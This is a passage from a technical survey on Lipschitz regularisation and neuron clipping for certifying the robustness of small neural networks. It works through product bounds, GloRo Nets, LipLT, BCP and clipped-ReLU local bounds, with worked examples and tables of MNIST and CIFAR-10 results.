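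Rescaling can also tighten the bound of a trained ReLU network without retraining. A search finds the positive scale factors that minimise the product of the norms. The resulting bound can still be larger than L. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has L = 1, but no rescaling brings its product bound below 2.

### When training makes the product bound tight

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this penalty in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*. The results in this part are from the first version, published in March 2026 and titled *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training*, which adds the product bound to the loss with a fixed λ. The third version, from November 2026, instead trains networks to meet a chosen bound and compares them with networks with hard constraints.

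It lists three reasons why the product bound exceeds the true Lipschitz constant. The November version adds the scale of the hidden neurons, as in the example above.

A ReLU that is off contributes nothing to the slope, but the product bound is calculated as if it were on. Activations whose slope always has size 1, such as the absolute value |z|, remove this source of looseness. Giving each hidden unit two outputs, cos z and sin z, also removes it. Their slopes are −sin z and cos z, whose squares always add up to 1, so a small change in z moves the pair of outputs by an equal distance, whatever the value of z.

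**Biases.** The product bound does not depend on the biases, although they can change how steep the function is. The network ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 1) is zero everywhere, so L = 0. Changing one bias gives ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1), which rises with slope 1 between −1 and 1. The product bound is 2 for both. The cosine–sine pair avoids this problem because it needs no biases. Adding a constant to z only replaces cos z and sin z with linear combinations of the two, which the next layer's weights can already produce.

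**Ill-conditioned weights.** A matrix is ill-conditioned if it stretches some directions much more than others. Suppose one layer doubles x₁, the next halves it, and both leave x₂ unchanged. Together they compute the identity, so L = 1, but their norms are 2 and 1, and the product of their norms gives a bound of 2. When layers of square matrices with no activations between them compute the identity, the bound is exact only if each matrix stretches every direction equally.

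The penalty itself counteracts the third obstruction. A spectral norm measures only how much a matrix stretches the direction it stretches most, so the stretching in other directions can grow to that level without increasing the penalty. Kuang and colleagues found that, after training on MNIST, the singular values of the penalised weight matrices, which measure the stretching in each direction, had clustered near the largest one.

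For a network with one cosine–sine layer, they also prove that the product bound is at most √2·κ(W) times L if the first weight matrix W has full rank, where κ(W) is the ratio of W's largest singular value to its smallest. This guarantee is weak in practice. On Iris, a small data set of flower measurements, the penalised network had a product bound of 5.84, but the theorem implied only that L was at least 0.82. A direct search found a pair of inputs with a ratio of 5.84, so the product bound was essentially exact.

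The MNIST experiment used two hidden layers of 128 cosine–sine units. To judge tightness, the team searched for the steepest pair of inputs twenty times and kept the steepest slope found, which is a lower bound on L. They compared the product penalty with two older penalties, the sum of the layers' spectral norms and the Frobenius norm, which is close to ordinary weight decay. Certified error is the share of test images that the network gets wrong or cannot certify, here for changes of up to 0.25 in l2.

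| Penalty | Product bound | Steepest pair | Ratio | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 187.3 | 59.0 | 3.18 | 1.70% | 100% |
| Frobenius norm | 36.0 | 18.1 | 1.99 | 1.58% | 99.5% |
| Sum of spectral norms | 11.2 | 9.2 | 1.22 | 1.49% | 17.2% |
| Product bound | 5.69 | 5.18 | 1.10 | 1.41% | 7.7% |

The unpenalised network's true constant is at least 59 and the penalised network's is at most 5.69, so the penalty reduced L about tenfold. The bound can be at most about 10% too high. Kuang and colleagues attribute the difference between the product and sum penalties to the choice of λ, since the two have similar gradients at the optimum. The Frobenius norm penalty differed more from these two. It made the network harder to attack but did not improve the bound, and almost no image could be certified at 0.25.

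A certificate can be loose even when the bound on L is tight. At a radius of 0.5, the certified error of the product-penalised network was 31.6%, while an attack raised the actual error only to 4.9%. The difference is the 27% of images that were neither certified as robust nor misclassified under attack. Most images probably lie in regions where the network is much less steep than L allows.

In earlier work, Xu and Sivaranjani trained an MNIST network with a Jacobian penalty. It resisted attacks about as well as the product-penalised network, with error rates within one percentage point at each radius. But its local Lipschitz bounds for a radius of 0.5 were about ten times larger than the bound of 5.69 proved to hold everywhere for the product-penalised network.

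Small perception networks mostly use ReLUs, so it matters whether the result depends on the unusual activation. Kuang and colleagues repeated the experiment with several others and consider ReLU unsuitable for the product bound. The ReLU network had the highest bound of those tested, at 6.37, and its certified error at 0.5 was 46%, against 22% for the absolute value. However, the steepest pair of inputs found for it had a ratio of output change to input change of 5.88, so the bound was at most 8% too high. The penalty therefore made the bound tight with ReLUs too, but the network ended up somewhat steeper and fitted the data less well.

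The choice of norm made a much bigger difference. In l∞, with absolute-value activations, the penalty reduced the product bound from about 20,600 to 152, but the steepest pair had a ratio of only 45. When every pixel could change by 1/32, an attack produced an error of 2.8%, while the certified error was 83%. The product penalty's success in l2 therefore does not carry over to limits on the change in each pixel.

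### Building the bound into a margin loss

A classifier's certified radius depends on its margin divided by L, so reducing L does not increase the radius if the margins shrink in proportion. Two methods include both the margin and L in the loss.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add one more class to the network, meaning "not certified". Let Kᵢ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of score yᵢ, and let j be the predicted class. The extra class gets the score

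y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·ε over all classes i other than j

The value y⊥ is the highest score a rival could reach, relative to the winner, if the rival rose and the winner fell by the maximum amount within distance ε. If the winner's score is higher than y⊥, no input change of size ε can alter the label. Suppose the scores are 6, 4 and 1, and every Kᵢ is 2. At ε = 0.4, y⊥ is 4 + (2 + 2) × 0.4 = 5.6, which is below 6, so the network certifies its prediction. At ε = 0.6, y⊥ is 6.4, so the network outputs "not certified".

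Training such a network, a GloRo Net, takes little extra machinery. "Not certified" is never the right answer for a training image, so the ordinary classification loss punishes a correct prediction without a certificate much as it punishes a wrong one. To reduce the loss, training has to widen the margins or lower the bounds. Leino and colleagues obtained better results with a loss that separates the two aims:

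loss = cross-entropy(f(x), y) + λ · KL(f^ε(x) ‖ f(x))

Cross-entropy is the standard classification loss. The second term measures how much the output probabilities change when the network includes the extra class, which lets the user trade accuracy against certification.

The bounds Kᵢ are products of spectral norms, so a GloRo Net yields a proved bound. Leino and colleagues estimate these norms by power iteration. During training they run only a few steps each time, starting from the previous result, and before certification they run it to convergence. On MNIST, 63% of test images were classified correctly and certified at an l2 radius of 1.58. Leino and colleagues found that the product bound is loose for l∞ too.

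Their formula assumes that the winning and rival scores each change by their maximum amount, although both may not be able to do so at once. They also give a tighter version that bounds the difference between the two scores directly. In the example, if 2 is also the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores, the tighter version raises the certified radius from 0.5 to 0.71, which matches the result of Tsuzuku and colleagues' formula.

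Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, use such differences throughout. For an image whose correct class is y, let z_y − zᵢ be its lead over class i and L_yi an upper bound on that lead's Lipschitz constant. Then

R = the smallest value of (z_y − zᵢ) / L_yi over all other classes i

is a certified radius. The rival that limits R need not be the runner-up. If the winner leads one class by 2 with a constant of 2, and another by 5 with a constant of 10, the two ratios are 1 and 0.5. The class that is further behind is the nearer threat.

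The training loss adds a term that falls as R grows, for correctly classified images only:

loss = −margin + λ · g(R), where g is a decreasing function

In practice, the calculation replaces both the margin and the minimum in R with smooth lower bounds. The smooth version of R depends on all the classes, so every rival class affects the gradient, not only the closest one.

For the constants L_yi, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues developed LipLT, a bound that is tighter than the product bound and still differentiable. It splits each activation into a straight line and a remainder. For a ReLU,

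ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2

The straight part of a hidden layer merges with the weight matrices around it, and the remainder has a Lipschitz constant of only ½. With one hidden layer the result is Combettes and Pesquet's average:

L ≤ ½·‖W₁W₀‖ + ½·‖W₁‖·‖W₀‖

It can never exceed the product bound, because ‖W₁W₀‖ is at most ‖W₁‖·‖W₀‖.

A refinement for l2 replaces the second term with ½·√‖W₀ᵀTW₀‖, where T is a diagonal matrix large enough for T − W₁ᵀW₁ to have no negative eigenvalues. A simple formula sets each diagonal entry of T to the sum of the absolute values in the same row of W₁ᵀW₁. In the two-neuron example with its original weights, the entries are 3 and 6, which lowers the bound from 3.65 to 3.15. The best entries are 2 and 8, which give the exact value, 2.83. Adjusting T corrects for badly scaled neurons without changing the weights.

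For deeper networks, LipLT also accounts for how successive layers interact. It is less accurate than LipSDP, but it can run inside the training loop of much larger networks. A more accurate bound also improves training, because a penalty on an inflated bound keeps flattening the function after the true radius is large enough.

### Whether the product bound restricts a network too much

Bungert and colleagues penalise measured slopes because they regard layer-by-layer bounds as very imprecise. Keeping such a bound small may reduce a network's expressivity, so it can no longer represent some functions it needs, and may even make the network less robust.

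Their example is the absolute value of a single input x. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Both weight matrices have norm √2, so the product bound is 2. No ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute |x| with a smaller product bound. At x = 0 the slope of |x| jumps from −1 to 1, and a neuron with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a can contribute at most |a·w| to that jump. The values of |a·w| must therefore add up to at least 2, and the product of the two matrix norms is at least as large as this sum. A limit of 1 on the product bound would therefore exclude |x|, although its true Lipschitz constant meets the limit.

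The example shows that the restriction does affect ReLUs. But if the activation function is the absolute value, one neuron with weights of 1 computes |x|, and the product bound is 1. This is the reason to change the activation function along with the loss, as Kuang and colleagues do.

Leino and colleagues prove that requiring a small global Lipschitz constant does not in principle rule out good classifiers, although local constants can be much smaller than even an exact global one. If a classifier can certify a finite set of inputs at radius ε with local constants, any two of those inputs with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, because their certified neighbourhoods cannot overlap. One can therefore draw a boundary midway between the classes and define a new function that rises steadily with the distance from it. This function is equally steep everywhere, so its global constant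 equals its local one, and it certifies the same inputs.

The proof constructs a function, but training may not find a network that computes it. Leino and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the product bound may be too loose even for a network whose true global constant would suffice. The MNIST results show that training can come close in l2 on an easy task, but not whether it can do so on harder images, where inputs of different classes may lie closer together and the network has more layers.

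### Penalties and hard constraints

A penalty makes a large bound expensive, while a hard constraint makes it impossible. The usual constraint builds the network from 1-Lipschitz layers, which cannot lengthen any change in their input. The simplest method divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. More elaborate ones use layers of the form

h(x) = x − WᵀT·ReLU(Wx)

with a positive diagonal matrix T that is small enough relative to W. For a single input and a single neuron with weight w and scale t, the slope of h is 1 when the neuron is off and 1 − t·w² when it is on. As long as t·w² is at most 2, both lie between −1 and 1. When t·w² equals 2, h(x) is −|x|, so this design can represent the function that ordinary ReLU layers cannot represent within a product bound of 1.

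In a constrained network, the user chooses the Lipschitz bound in advance, and the network satisfies it at every stage of training. With a penalty, the user chooses λ instead and learns the bound only at the end. However, a layer with a guaranteed constant of 1 may have a smaller actual constant. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues warn that a stack of such layers can shrink differences between inputs more than intended, leaving the network less steep than its bound allows.

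The November version of Kuang and colleagues' paper makes the penalty act close to a constraint. The user sets a target L*, and every 200 steps the program multiplies λ by the ratio of the current product bound to L*, so λ grows when the bound is above the target and shrinks when it is below. On MNIST, with ten targets, every final cosine–sine network met its target except one, which missed by 0.23%. Layers with hard constraints, by contrast, meet the target exactly by construction.

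With this method, the cosine–sine networks reached a lower cross-entropy for most of the targets than four designs with hard constraints: Sandwich layers, Almost-Orthogonal Layers, Convex Potential Layers and SDP-based Lipschitz Layers. The comparison used the loss on training images, so it measures how well a network can fit the data under a given bound and gives little evidence about accuracy or certified radii on new images. The same version also reports the lowest reconstruction error for autoencoders, networks that compress an image and restore it. Those networks had a constant of at most 1 in a norm learned during training, which is a different guarantee from a bound in l2.

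The March version compares ReLU networks constrained by a semidefinite condition with absolute-value networks constrained by the product bound, using the same Lipschitz limit for both on MNIST. The product-bound networks had a test accuracy of 98.46% and a training loss of 0.03, compared with 97.78% and 0.12 for the semidefinite-constrained networks. Kuang and colleagues conclude that the semidefinite constraint is more restrictive.

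That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because the activation function changed along with the constraint. For any one ReLU network, the bound from LipSDP-Neuron is never larger than the product bound, so every ReLU network that meets a limit under the product bound also meets it under the semidefinite condition. The semidefinite condition is therefore less restrictive for ReLUs, and the difference in accuracy must come from the activation, from how well the optimiser works with each set-up, or from both. The experiment does support the practical point that a simple bound with a suitable activation can do better than a sophisticated bound with ReLUs, and with much less computation.

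### What a smaller constant costs in accuracy

A classifier's L can be reduced without losing accuracy. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by ten divides both L and every margin by ten, so the labels and certified radii stay the same. The cross-entropy loss prevents training from reducing L in this trivial way, because the loss falls as the margins grow and so counteracts the penalty.

The real cost arises where images of different classes lie close together. Suppose that two such images are a distance d apart and that the network classifies both correctly with margin m. Between them, the gap between the two scores has to change by at least 2m, and it can change by at most √2·L·d. Hence

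m ≤ L·d / √2

With a Lipschitz constant of L = 2, two images with different labels at a distance of 1 cannot both have margins above 1.41. A Lipschitz penalty therefore reduces the margins of borderline images most, and some of these may be misclassified. Requiring certificates has a similar limit, because no classifier can be both correct and robust at radius ε on two images with different labels that are less than 2ε apart.

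On easy data, Lipschitz regularisation reduced accuracy only slightly or improved it. The l2 penalty reduced Kuang and colleagues' MNIST error from 1.70% to 1.41%, although the training loss rose. On Iris, training accuracy fell from 100% to 98.3% while test accuracy rose from 93.3% to 96.7%. In both cases the unpenalised network had overfitted. With the l∞ penalty and absolute-value activations, MNIST accuracy fell from 98.29% to 98.22%, which is within the variation between runs.

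Stronger regularisation reduces clean accuracy. On clothing pictures, CLIP raised accuracy under attack from 1.9% to 14.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 83.1%. Part of that drop was deliberate, because the algorithm raised λ until training accuracy fell to its 85% target. On MNIST, CLIP with a 90% target improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, and clean accuracy fell below that of ordinary training only at the 85% target.

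Too small a limit on the Lipschitz constant L makes a position estimator inaccurate, because its outputs have a fixed scale, whereas a classifier's scores can shrink without changing any label. Suppose moving an aircraft sideways by 1 metre changes the camera image by 2 in l2 norm. A network that tracks the movement exactly must then have an L of at least 0.5 metres per unit of image change. If L is limited to 0.25, the estimate can move by at most half a metre.

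## What neuron clipping does to a network

Neuron clipping changes the network itself by capping each hidden neuron's output, whereas Lipschitz regularisation changes the training loss. The cap limits how far a large disturbance can spread and creates flat regions where a neuron does not respond to small input changes. These flat regions can lower a local Lipschitz bound but not the product bound.

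### The clipped ReLU

The usual activation for this purpose is the clipped ReLU,

min(max(z, 0), θ)

where z is the pre-activation and θ is a positive threshold. The output is 0 when z is negative, equals z between 0 and θ, and stays at θ when z is larger. A neuron with z above θ is saturated. All neurons may share one fixed threshold, as in the older activation ReLU6, which has a ceiling of 6. Alternatively, training may adjust a separate threshold for each layer or each neuron.

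Several other techniques have similar names. Gradient clipping limits the size of the gradients that update the weights during training, and does not change the activation function. Weight clipping keeps every weight within a range such as −0.1 to 0.1. Unlike neuron clipping, this limits the norms of the weight matrices and therefore the product bound. The training method CLIP penalises steep changes in the network's output between pairs of inputs, and does not clip weights, gradients or activations.

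Verifiers can also clip the region of inputs they are examining. When a verifier splits a neuron into cases, each case can occur only in part of that region. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes each part by linear constraints and uses these constraints to shrink the region or narrow the ranges of selected neurons. This speeds up the proof and does not alter the network.

### A ceiling on large disturbances

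In the two-neuron example, y = ReLU(2·x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂) − 3, a positive y means "obstacle". Suppose that the first sensor fails and reports 100 while the second reads 0. Then y = 197, a very confident false alarm. With a threshold of 1.5 on both hidden neurons, the network becomes

y = min(max(2·x₁, 0), 1.5) + 2·min(max(x₂, 0), 1.5) − 3

and the same readings give y = 1.5 + 0 − 3 = −1.5, which means "clear". The first sensor can no longer raise an alarm by itself, whatever it reports.

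The clipped network's output always lies between −3 and 1.5, so no input change can move it by more than 4.5. In general, if the last hidden layer has thresholds θ₁, …, θₙ and outgoing weights a₁, …, aₙ, the output can change by at most

|a₁|·θ₁ + … + |aₙ|·θₙ

The limit from clipping does not grow with the size of the disturbance, as a Lipschitz bound does, so it is useful against large faults but loose for small perturbations. With L = 2.83, the Lipschitz bound on the change in y stays below the clipping limit of 4.5 until the input has moved by about 1.6.

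### Why the product bound stays the same

The slope of a clipped ReLU is either 0 or 1, as for an ordinary ReLU. The product bound uses the largest slope for every neuron, so it depends only on the weights and remains 4.47 in the example. The true Lipschitz constant also remains 2.83, because at an input such as (0.5, 0.5) both neurons are still between zero and their clipping thresholds.

Clipping can increase a network's Lipschitz constant. The function ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(x) is zero for every x, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. If both neurons are clipped at a threshold of 1, the first saturates at x = 0.5 and the second at x = 1. Between those points the output is 1 − 2x, so the Lipschitz constant is now 2. The product bound still holds, but adding thresholds to a trained network does not guarantee a smoother function.

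### Removing saturated neurons from a local bound

The benefit for certificates comes from neurons that stay constant throughout a region. A clipped neuron is constant there if its pre-activation never rises above 0 or never falls below θ. Its slope is then 0, and so is its diagonal entry of D₁ in the Jacobian, W₁ · D₁(x) · W₀. The row of W₀ that holds its incoming weights and the column of W₁ that holds its outgoing weights therefore have no effect on the Jacobian in this region, and both can be deleted before the norms are computed. Deleting rows or columns never increases a spectral norm, so the product of the norms of the reduced matrices is never larger than the product bound.

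An ordinary ReLU network allows the same deletion, but only for neurons that are off. Clipping extends it to neurons that are strongly on.

In the example, the pre-activations at the input (1, 1) are 2 and 1. With θ = 1.5, the first neuron saturates and the second does not, so y = 1.5 + 2 − 3 = 0.5. The first neuron's pre-activation is 2·x₁, which stays at 1.5 or more for every input change of length up to 0.25. Within that radius, the first row of W₀ and the first column of W₁ can be left out of the local bound. The remaining weights are 1 and 2, so the bound is 1 × 2 = 2, which certifies a radius of 0.5/2 = 0.25.

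This is the exact distance to the decision boundary, because lowering x₂ from 1 to 0.75 brings y to zero.

| At the input (1, 1), in l2 | Ordinary ReLU | Clipped at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score y | 1 | 0.5 |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.354 | 0.25 |
| Product bound | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| Radius certified by the product bound | 0.224 | 0.112 |
| Local bound after deleting constant neurons | 4.47 | 2 |
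| Radius certified by the local bound | 0.224 | 0.25 |

Clipping made the certificate exact but the network less robust at this input point. The local method's certified radius rose from 0.224 to 0.25 while the true distance fell, so a larger certified radius does not by itself show that a network has become more robust. With only the product bound, clipping halves the certified radius because the margin shrinks and the bound does not.

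The effect of clipping depends on the input and the norm. In the l∞ norm, the boundary is 0.25 from (1, 1) both before and after clipping. At (1, 0), which both networks label "clear", clipping increases the l2 distance to the boundary from 0.354 to 0.75. The ceiling moves the boundary towards (1, 1) and away from (1, 0).

### Finding the range of each neuron

A program needs a range for every pre-activation to decide which neurons are constant. *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound* (Lee, Lee and Park, 2020) introduced box constraint propagation (BCP), a fast way to compute these ranges during training. The main method for training clipped neurons builds on BCP, although BCP was not designed for them.

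BCP passes two enclosures of the possible activations through the network. One is a ball, whose radius is multiplied by the norm of each weight matrix. The other is a box, which gives each neuron a lower and an upper limit. At every linear layer BCP computes two ranges for each neuron:

- From the ball, the pre-activation can move by at most the length of the neuron's weight vector times the ball's radius.
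- From the box, it can move by at most the sum of the absolute weights, each multiplied by half the width of the matching input's range.

Both ranges are valid, so BCP keeps their overlap. At the last hidden layer, it searches the overlap of the ball and the box for the point that is worst for the correct class. The search starts at the worst point of the ball, moves any coordinates outside the box to its edge, and stretches the remaining coordinates until the point is back on the ball's surface. It repeats the last two steps until no coordinate is outside the box.

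In the unclipped example, an input change of length at most r around (1, 1) keeps the first layer's output within a ball of radius 2r. The box limits the first neuron's movement to 2r and the second's to r. The worst change in the ball lowers y by 4.47r, but it moves the second neuron by 1.79r, more than the box's limit of r. BCP reduces this movement to r and increases the first neuron's to 1.73r. The output then falls by at most 1.73r + 2r = 3.73r, so the certified radius rises from 0.224 to 0.268. With clipping, BCP certifies a radius of 0.25 at the same input, as does the local bound.

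Lee and colleagues trained the network on a mixture of its ordinary scores and these worst-case scores. The box reduced the distance between the two sets of scores by an average of 55% on MNIST, 46% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on TinyImageNet. Training was about 12 times faster than with CAP, a method that solves a relaxed optimisation problem for each image. On CIFAR-10, BCP and CAP had similar verified accuracy, but BCP had higher clean accuracy. The radius of the ball still depends on the full weight matrices, including the rows and columns of constant neurons.

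### Training networks to use their flat regions

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, replaced those full matrices with reduced ones and gave each neuron a clipped ReLU with its own learned threshold. For each training image, the method works as follows:

1. It computes a range for every pre-activation within the chosen perturbation size, using BCP's boxes.
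2. It marks the neurons that are constant over their range and deletes their rows and columns.
3. It estimates the norm of each reduced matrix by power iteration and multiplies the norms to get a local bound.
4. It uses the bound to compute worst-case scores, and updates the weights and thresholds to reduce the loss on these scores.

The local bound fits into existing training methods that use a global one. Huang and colleagues combined it with BCP and with GloRo, which adds a "not certified" class to the network.

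Each image has its own set of constant neurons and its own reduced matrices, so the program stores a starting vector for power iteration for each image and layer. With stored vectors and two iterations per update, a CIFAR-10 network reached a certified accuracy of 54.3%. With random starting vectors and two iterations, clean accuracy was higher, at 76.7%, but only 0.5% of images could be certified. Power iteration had not converged and was underestimating the norms, so training did little to reduce them. Ten iterations from random vectors raised the certified accuracy to 51.6%.

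### The hinge loss

Huang and colleagues also propose an extra loss to encourage constant neurons. For a neuron whose pre-activation ranges from l to u, it is

max(0, u) + max(0, θ − l)

The first term is zero when the neuron is off throughout the range, and the second is zero when it is saturated throughout. Training is meant to push each neuron into one of these flat regions.

The two terms conflict, however, because a neuron cannot be off and saturated at once. With θ = 1, a neuron with the range 0.4 to 0.6 is not constant and has a loss of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while a saturated neuron with the range 1.4 to 1.6 and an off neuron with the range −0.6 to −0.4 each have a loss of 1.6. With equal weights, the formula therefore gives a lower loss for narrow ranges and low thresholds but does not push neurons into the flat regions.

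The team's TinyImageNet experiments used a weight of only 0.1 for the second term. The losses then become 0.66 for the varying neuron, 1.6 for the saturated one and 0.16 for the one that is off. This version does favour constant neurons, but by switching them off, which can also happen with an ordinary ReLU.

### Results on image data

The experiments used l2 perturbations of up to 1.58 on MNIST and 36/255, or about 0.14, on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The networks had seven to ten layers, and one of the CIFAR-10 networks had 62,464 neurons, which is at the upper end of what counts as small. The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Attack" is the accuracy under a 100-step search for a misclassified input, and "local" means training with the local bound and clipped activations.

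| Data | Training | Clean | Attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | GloRo | 92.9 | 68.9 | 50.1 |
| MNIST | GloRo, local | 96.3 | 78.2 | 55.8 |
| MNIST | BCP | 92.4 | 65.8 | 47.9 |
| MNIST | BCP, local | 93.0 | 66.7 | 48.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | 70.7 | 63.8 | 49.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo, local | 76.4 | 69.2 | 51.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BCP | 65.7 | 60.8 | 51.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BCP, local | 70.7 | 64.8 | 54.3 |
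| TinyImageNet | BCP | 28.7 | 26.6 | 20.0 |
| TinyImageNet | BCP, local | 30.8 | 28.4 | 20.7 |

Verified accuracy rose by 0.7 to 5.7 percentage points in these comparisons, and clean accuracy rose in all of them. The "local" figures are the best of three training runs. The three runs averaged 54.0% for the CIFAR-10 network trained with BCP and 20.5% for the TinyImageNet network, so the gain on TinyImageNet is small. On MNIST, the best result was below the 63% that Leino and colleagues reported for a GloRo Net at the same radius.

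Huang and colleagues obtained higher scores with MaxMin, an activation function that sorts pairs of values. They clipped the larger value from above and the smaller from below, again with learned thresholds. Verified accuracy was 60.7% on CIFAR-10 and 23.4% on TinyImageNet, compared with 58.4% and 22.4% for GloRo with unclipped MaxMin.

### How much of the gain comes from clipping

The gain depends on training with the local bound. Applying the bound to a CIFAR-10 network already trained with ordinary BCP raised verified accuracy only from 51.3% to 51.8%, while training with the bound and clipped neurons raised it to 54.3%. In an ordinarily trained network, deleting constant neurons reduced the bound from about 1.5 billion to 480 million, which is still too large to be useful for certification.

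Even after training, the average local bound was 6.68, not much smaller than the same network's global product bound of 7.89. The product bound of the network trained with ordinary BCP was 11.35, so a large part of the improvement came from reducing the global bound. Constant neurons still mattered for the final certificates. The product bound alone could certify 51.0% of the test images, and the local bound raised this to 54.3%.

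More than 45% of rows and columns could be deleted. However, the network had more varying neurons than the one trained with ordinary BCP, despite its tighter bound. Huang and colleagues say this is because training makes the neurons that contribute most to the bound constant and lets the others vary to preserve accuracy.

The hinge loss had zero weight in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results. On TinyImageNet, the clipped network's verified accuracy without the hinge loss was 19.9%, no better than BCP's 20.0%. The best hinge-loss weight raised it to 20.7%, but a weight ten times larger gave 19.8%.

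These experiments support combining a local bound with clipped neurons, but they do not show how much the clipping contributes. Huang and colleagues do not report a comparison between ordinary and clipped ReLUs trained with the same local bound. Some or most of the gain could come from neurons that are off, which the local bound can delete even when the ReLUs have no ceiling.

### Later methods and scores

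These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report much higher certified accuracies at the same radius of 36/255:

| Data | Best score with clipping (2021) | LipNeXt (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.7% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | not reported | 81.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 23.4% | 35.0% |

Instead of clipping its neurons, LipNeXt applies the absolute value to three quarters of its channels and leaves the rest unchanged, so every slope is 1 or −1 and there are no flat regions. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve the length of every vector. The product bound is therefore 1, and the network does not need a local bound to correct for neurons that are off or saturated.

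The compared networks differ greatly in size. The LipNeXt networks in the table have 256 or 512 million parameters, while the six-convolution CIFAR-10 network that Lee and colleagues used has about 2.3 million. The smallest CIFAR-10 network that Hu and colleagues compared has 18 million parameters and a certified accuracy of 64.3%. They report no MNIST results, so their work doesn't show whether clipping has an advantage in much smaller networks.

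The clipped ReLU is still in use. *SPLITZ* (2024) uses Huang and colleagues' local training method for the first half of a classifier and combines it with randomised smoothing, which bases its predictions on many noisy samples. Certificates from randomised smoothing hold only with high probability.

### Clipping and a gradient penalty against hardware noise

*Improving Noise Tolerance of Mixed-Signal Neural Networks* (Klachko, Mahmoodi and Strukov, 2019) compares clipping with a penalty on gradients, then tests the two together. The network was a small convolutional one, intended for a chip that computes partly with analogue currents. Such chips use little power, but thermal and electrical noise disturbs their calculations. The researchers trained the network on CIFAR-10 in software and simulated the chip's noise during testing.

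Clipping reduces the effect of noise on this hardware, a benefit unrelated to Lipschitz bounds. The chip has to represent a layer's largest activation with a fixed maximum current. If a few activations are very large, the ordinary ones get only a small part of the available range, and the noise is large in comparison. In the study's noise model, the variance of the noise is proportional to the largest activation. Reducing that activation to a quarter of its value therefore halves the noise's standard deviation, even if the other signals stay the same.

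The penalty discourages large gradients of the loss with respect to the weights, so that small errors in the weights have less effect on the loss. Lipschitz regularisation instead limits the effect of changes in the input. A variant of the penalty that used the gradients at the pre-activations gave similar results.

The noise was strongest at the lowest current, 1 nanoampere. All four networks normalised their outputs, which itself made them less sensitive to noise.

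| Added to training | Accuracy at 1 nA |
|---|---|
| Neither | 42.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 53.5% |
| Clipping | 62.8% |
| Gradient penalty and clipping | 67.3% |

Combining the gradient penalty with clipping worked better than either alone only at this current. At every higher current, adding the penalty to clipping reduced accuracy. Simulating the noise during training was more effective than either measure. Together with clipping and normalised outputs, it gave 78.0% accuracy at 1 nanoampere, compared with 88.1% for the network without noise. Adding the gradient penalty to noise and clipping brought no further gain.

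Klachko and colleagues first tuned the thresholds by hand, which was slow because changing one layer's threshold altered the best value for the others. They then learned one threshold per layer during training. Each threshold's gradient was the sum of the gradients of the activations it clipped, and a penalty on large thresholds pulled all of them down. Learned thresholds gave at least as high an accuracy as hand-tuned ones.

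The study shows that clipping and a gradient penalty can complement each other, but only in very noisy conditions. It involves random noise inside the network rather than worst-case changes to the image, and it provides no certificates. It is therefore weak evidence about combining clipping with Lipschitz regularisation in a perception network.

### What clipping costs

Clipping reduces margins because a saturated neuron cannot contribute more than its threshold. Further training after clipping can sometimes restore the margin by changing other parameters. In the two-neuron example, raising the constant from −3 to −2.5 brings the score at (1, 1) back to 1. The boundary is then 0.5 away from both (1, 1) and (1, 0), compared with 0.354 in the original network. The local bound still certifies only 0.25 at (1, 1), since the first neuron may not stay saturated beyond that radius.

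Clipping lowers accuracy if the large values it removes carry useful information. At the readings (2, −1), the original example gives y = 1, "obstacle". After clipping with the constant at −3, it gives y = −1.5, "clear". The ceiling prevents a faulty first sensor from raising a false alarm, but it also prevents a working one from reporting a real obstacle by itself.

A position estimator has a similar problem if every neuron in a layer is saturated around an image. The estimate is then the same for all nearby images, including those in which the aircraft has moved. The local Lipschitz constant is zero, but the estimator is useless in that region.

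Klachko and colleagues found that setting the ceiling too low reduced accuracy on their chip, because the smaller range of activations required more precise weights than the hardware could store. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, networks with clipping had higher clean accuracy than the corresponding networks without it. Both used certified training, however, and both had much lower clean accuracy than ordinarily trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the clipped BCP network had a clean accuracy of 70.7%, against 87.5% for an ordinarily trained network of the same design.

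When an image saturates a neuron, the task loss also gives no gradient for the neuron's incoming weights, because a small change to them doesn't affect the neuron's output. The outgoing weights and the threshold can still change. A neuron that is saturated for every training image only adds a constant to the next layer.

Even without clipping, ordinary ReLUs lose some of the gradient when they are off. Brau and colleagues contrast them with activations that sort their inputs, such as MaxMin. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the size of the gradient. Clipping a MaxMin activation removes part of this advantage.

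Training with a local bound also takes longer. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the training images took 70 seconds with Huang and colleagues' method, 26 seconds with BCP and 6.5 seconds with GloRo. Certification adds less time, because the program needs the local bound only for images that the product bound cannot certify and whose classification an attack cannot change. These were 13.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Each clipped neuron also has a second kink, at θ, which can give a verifier an extra case to check.

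## Which hyperparameter values have been reported

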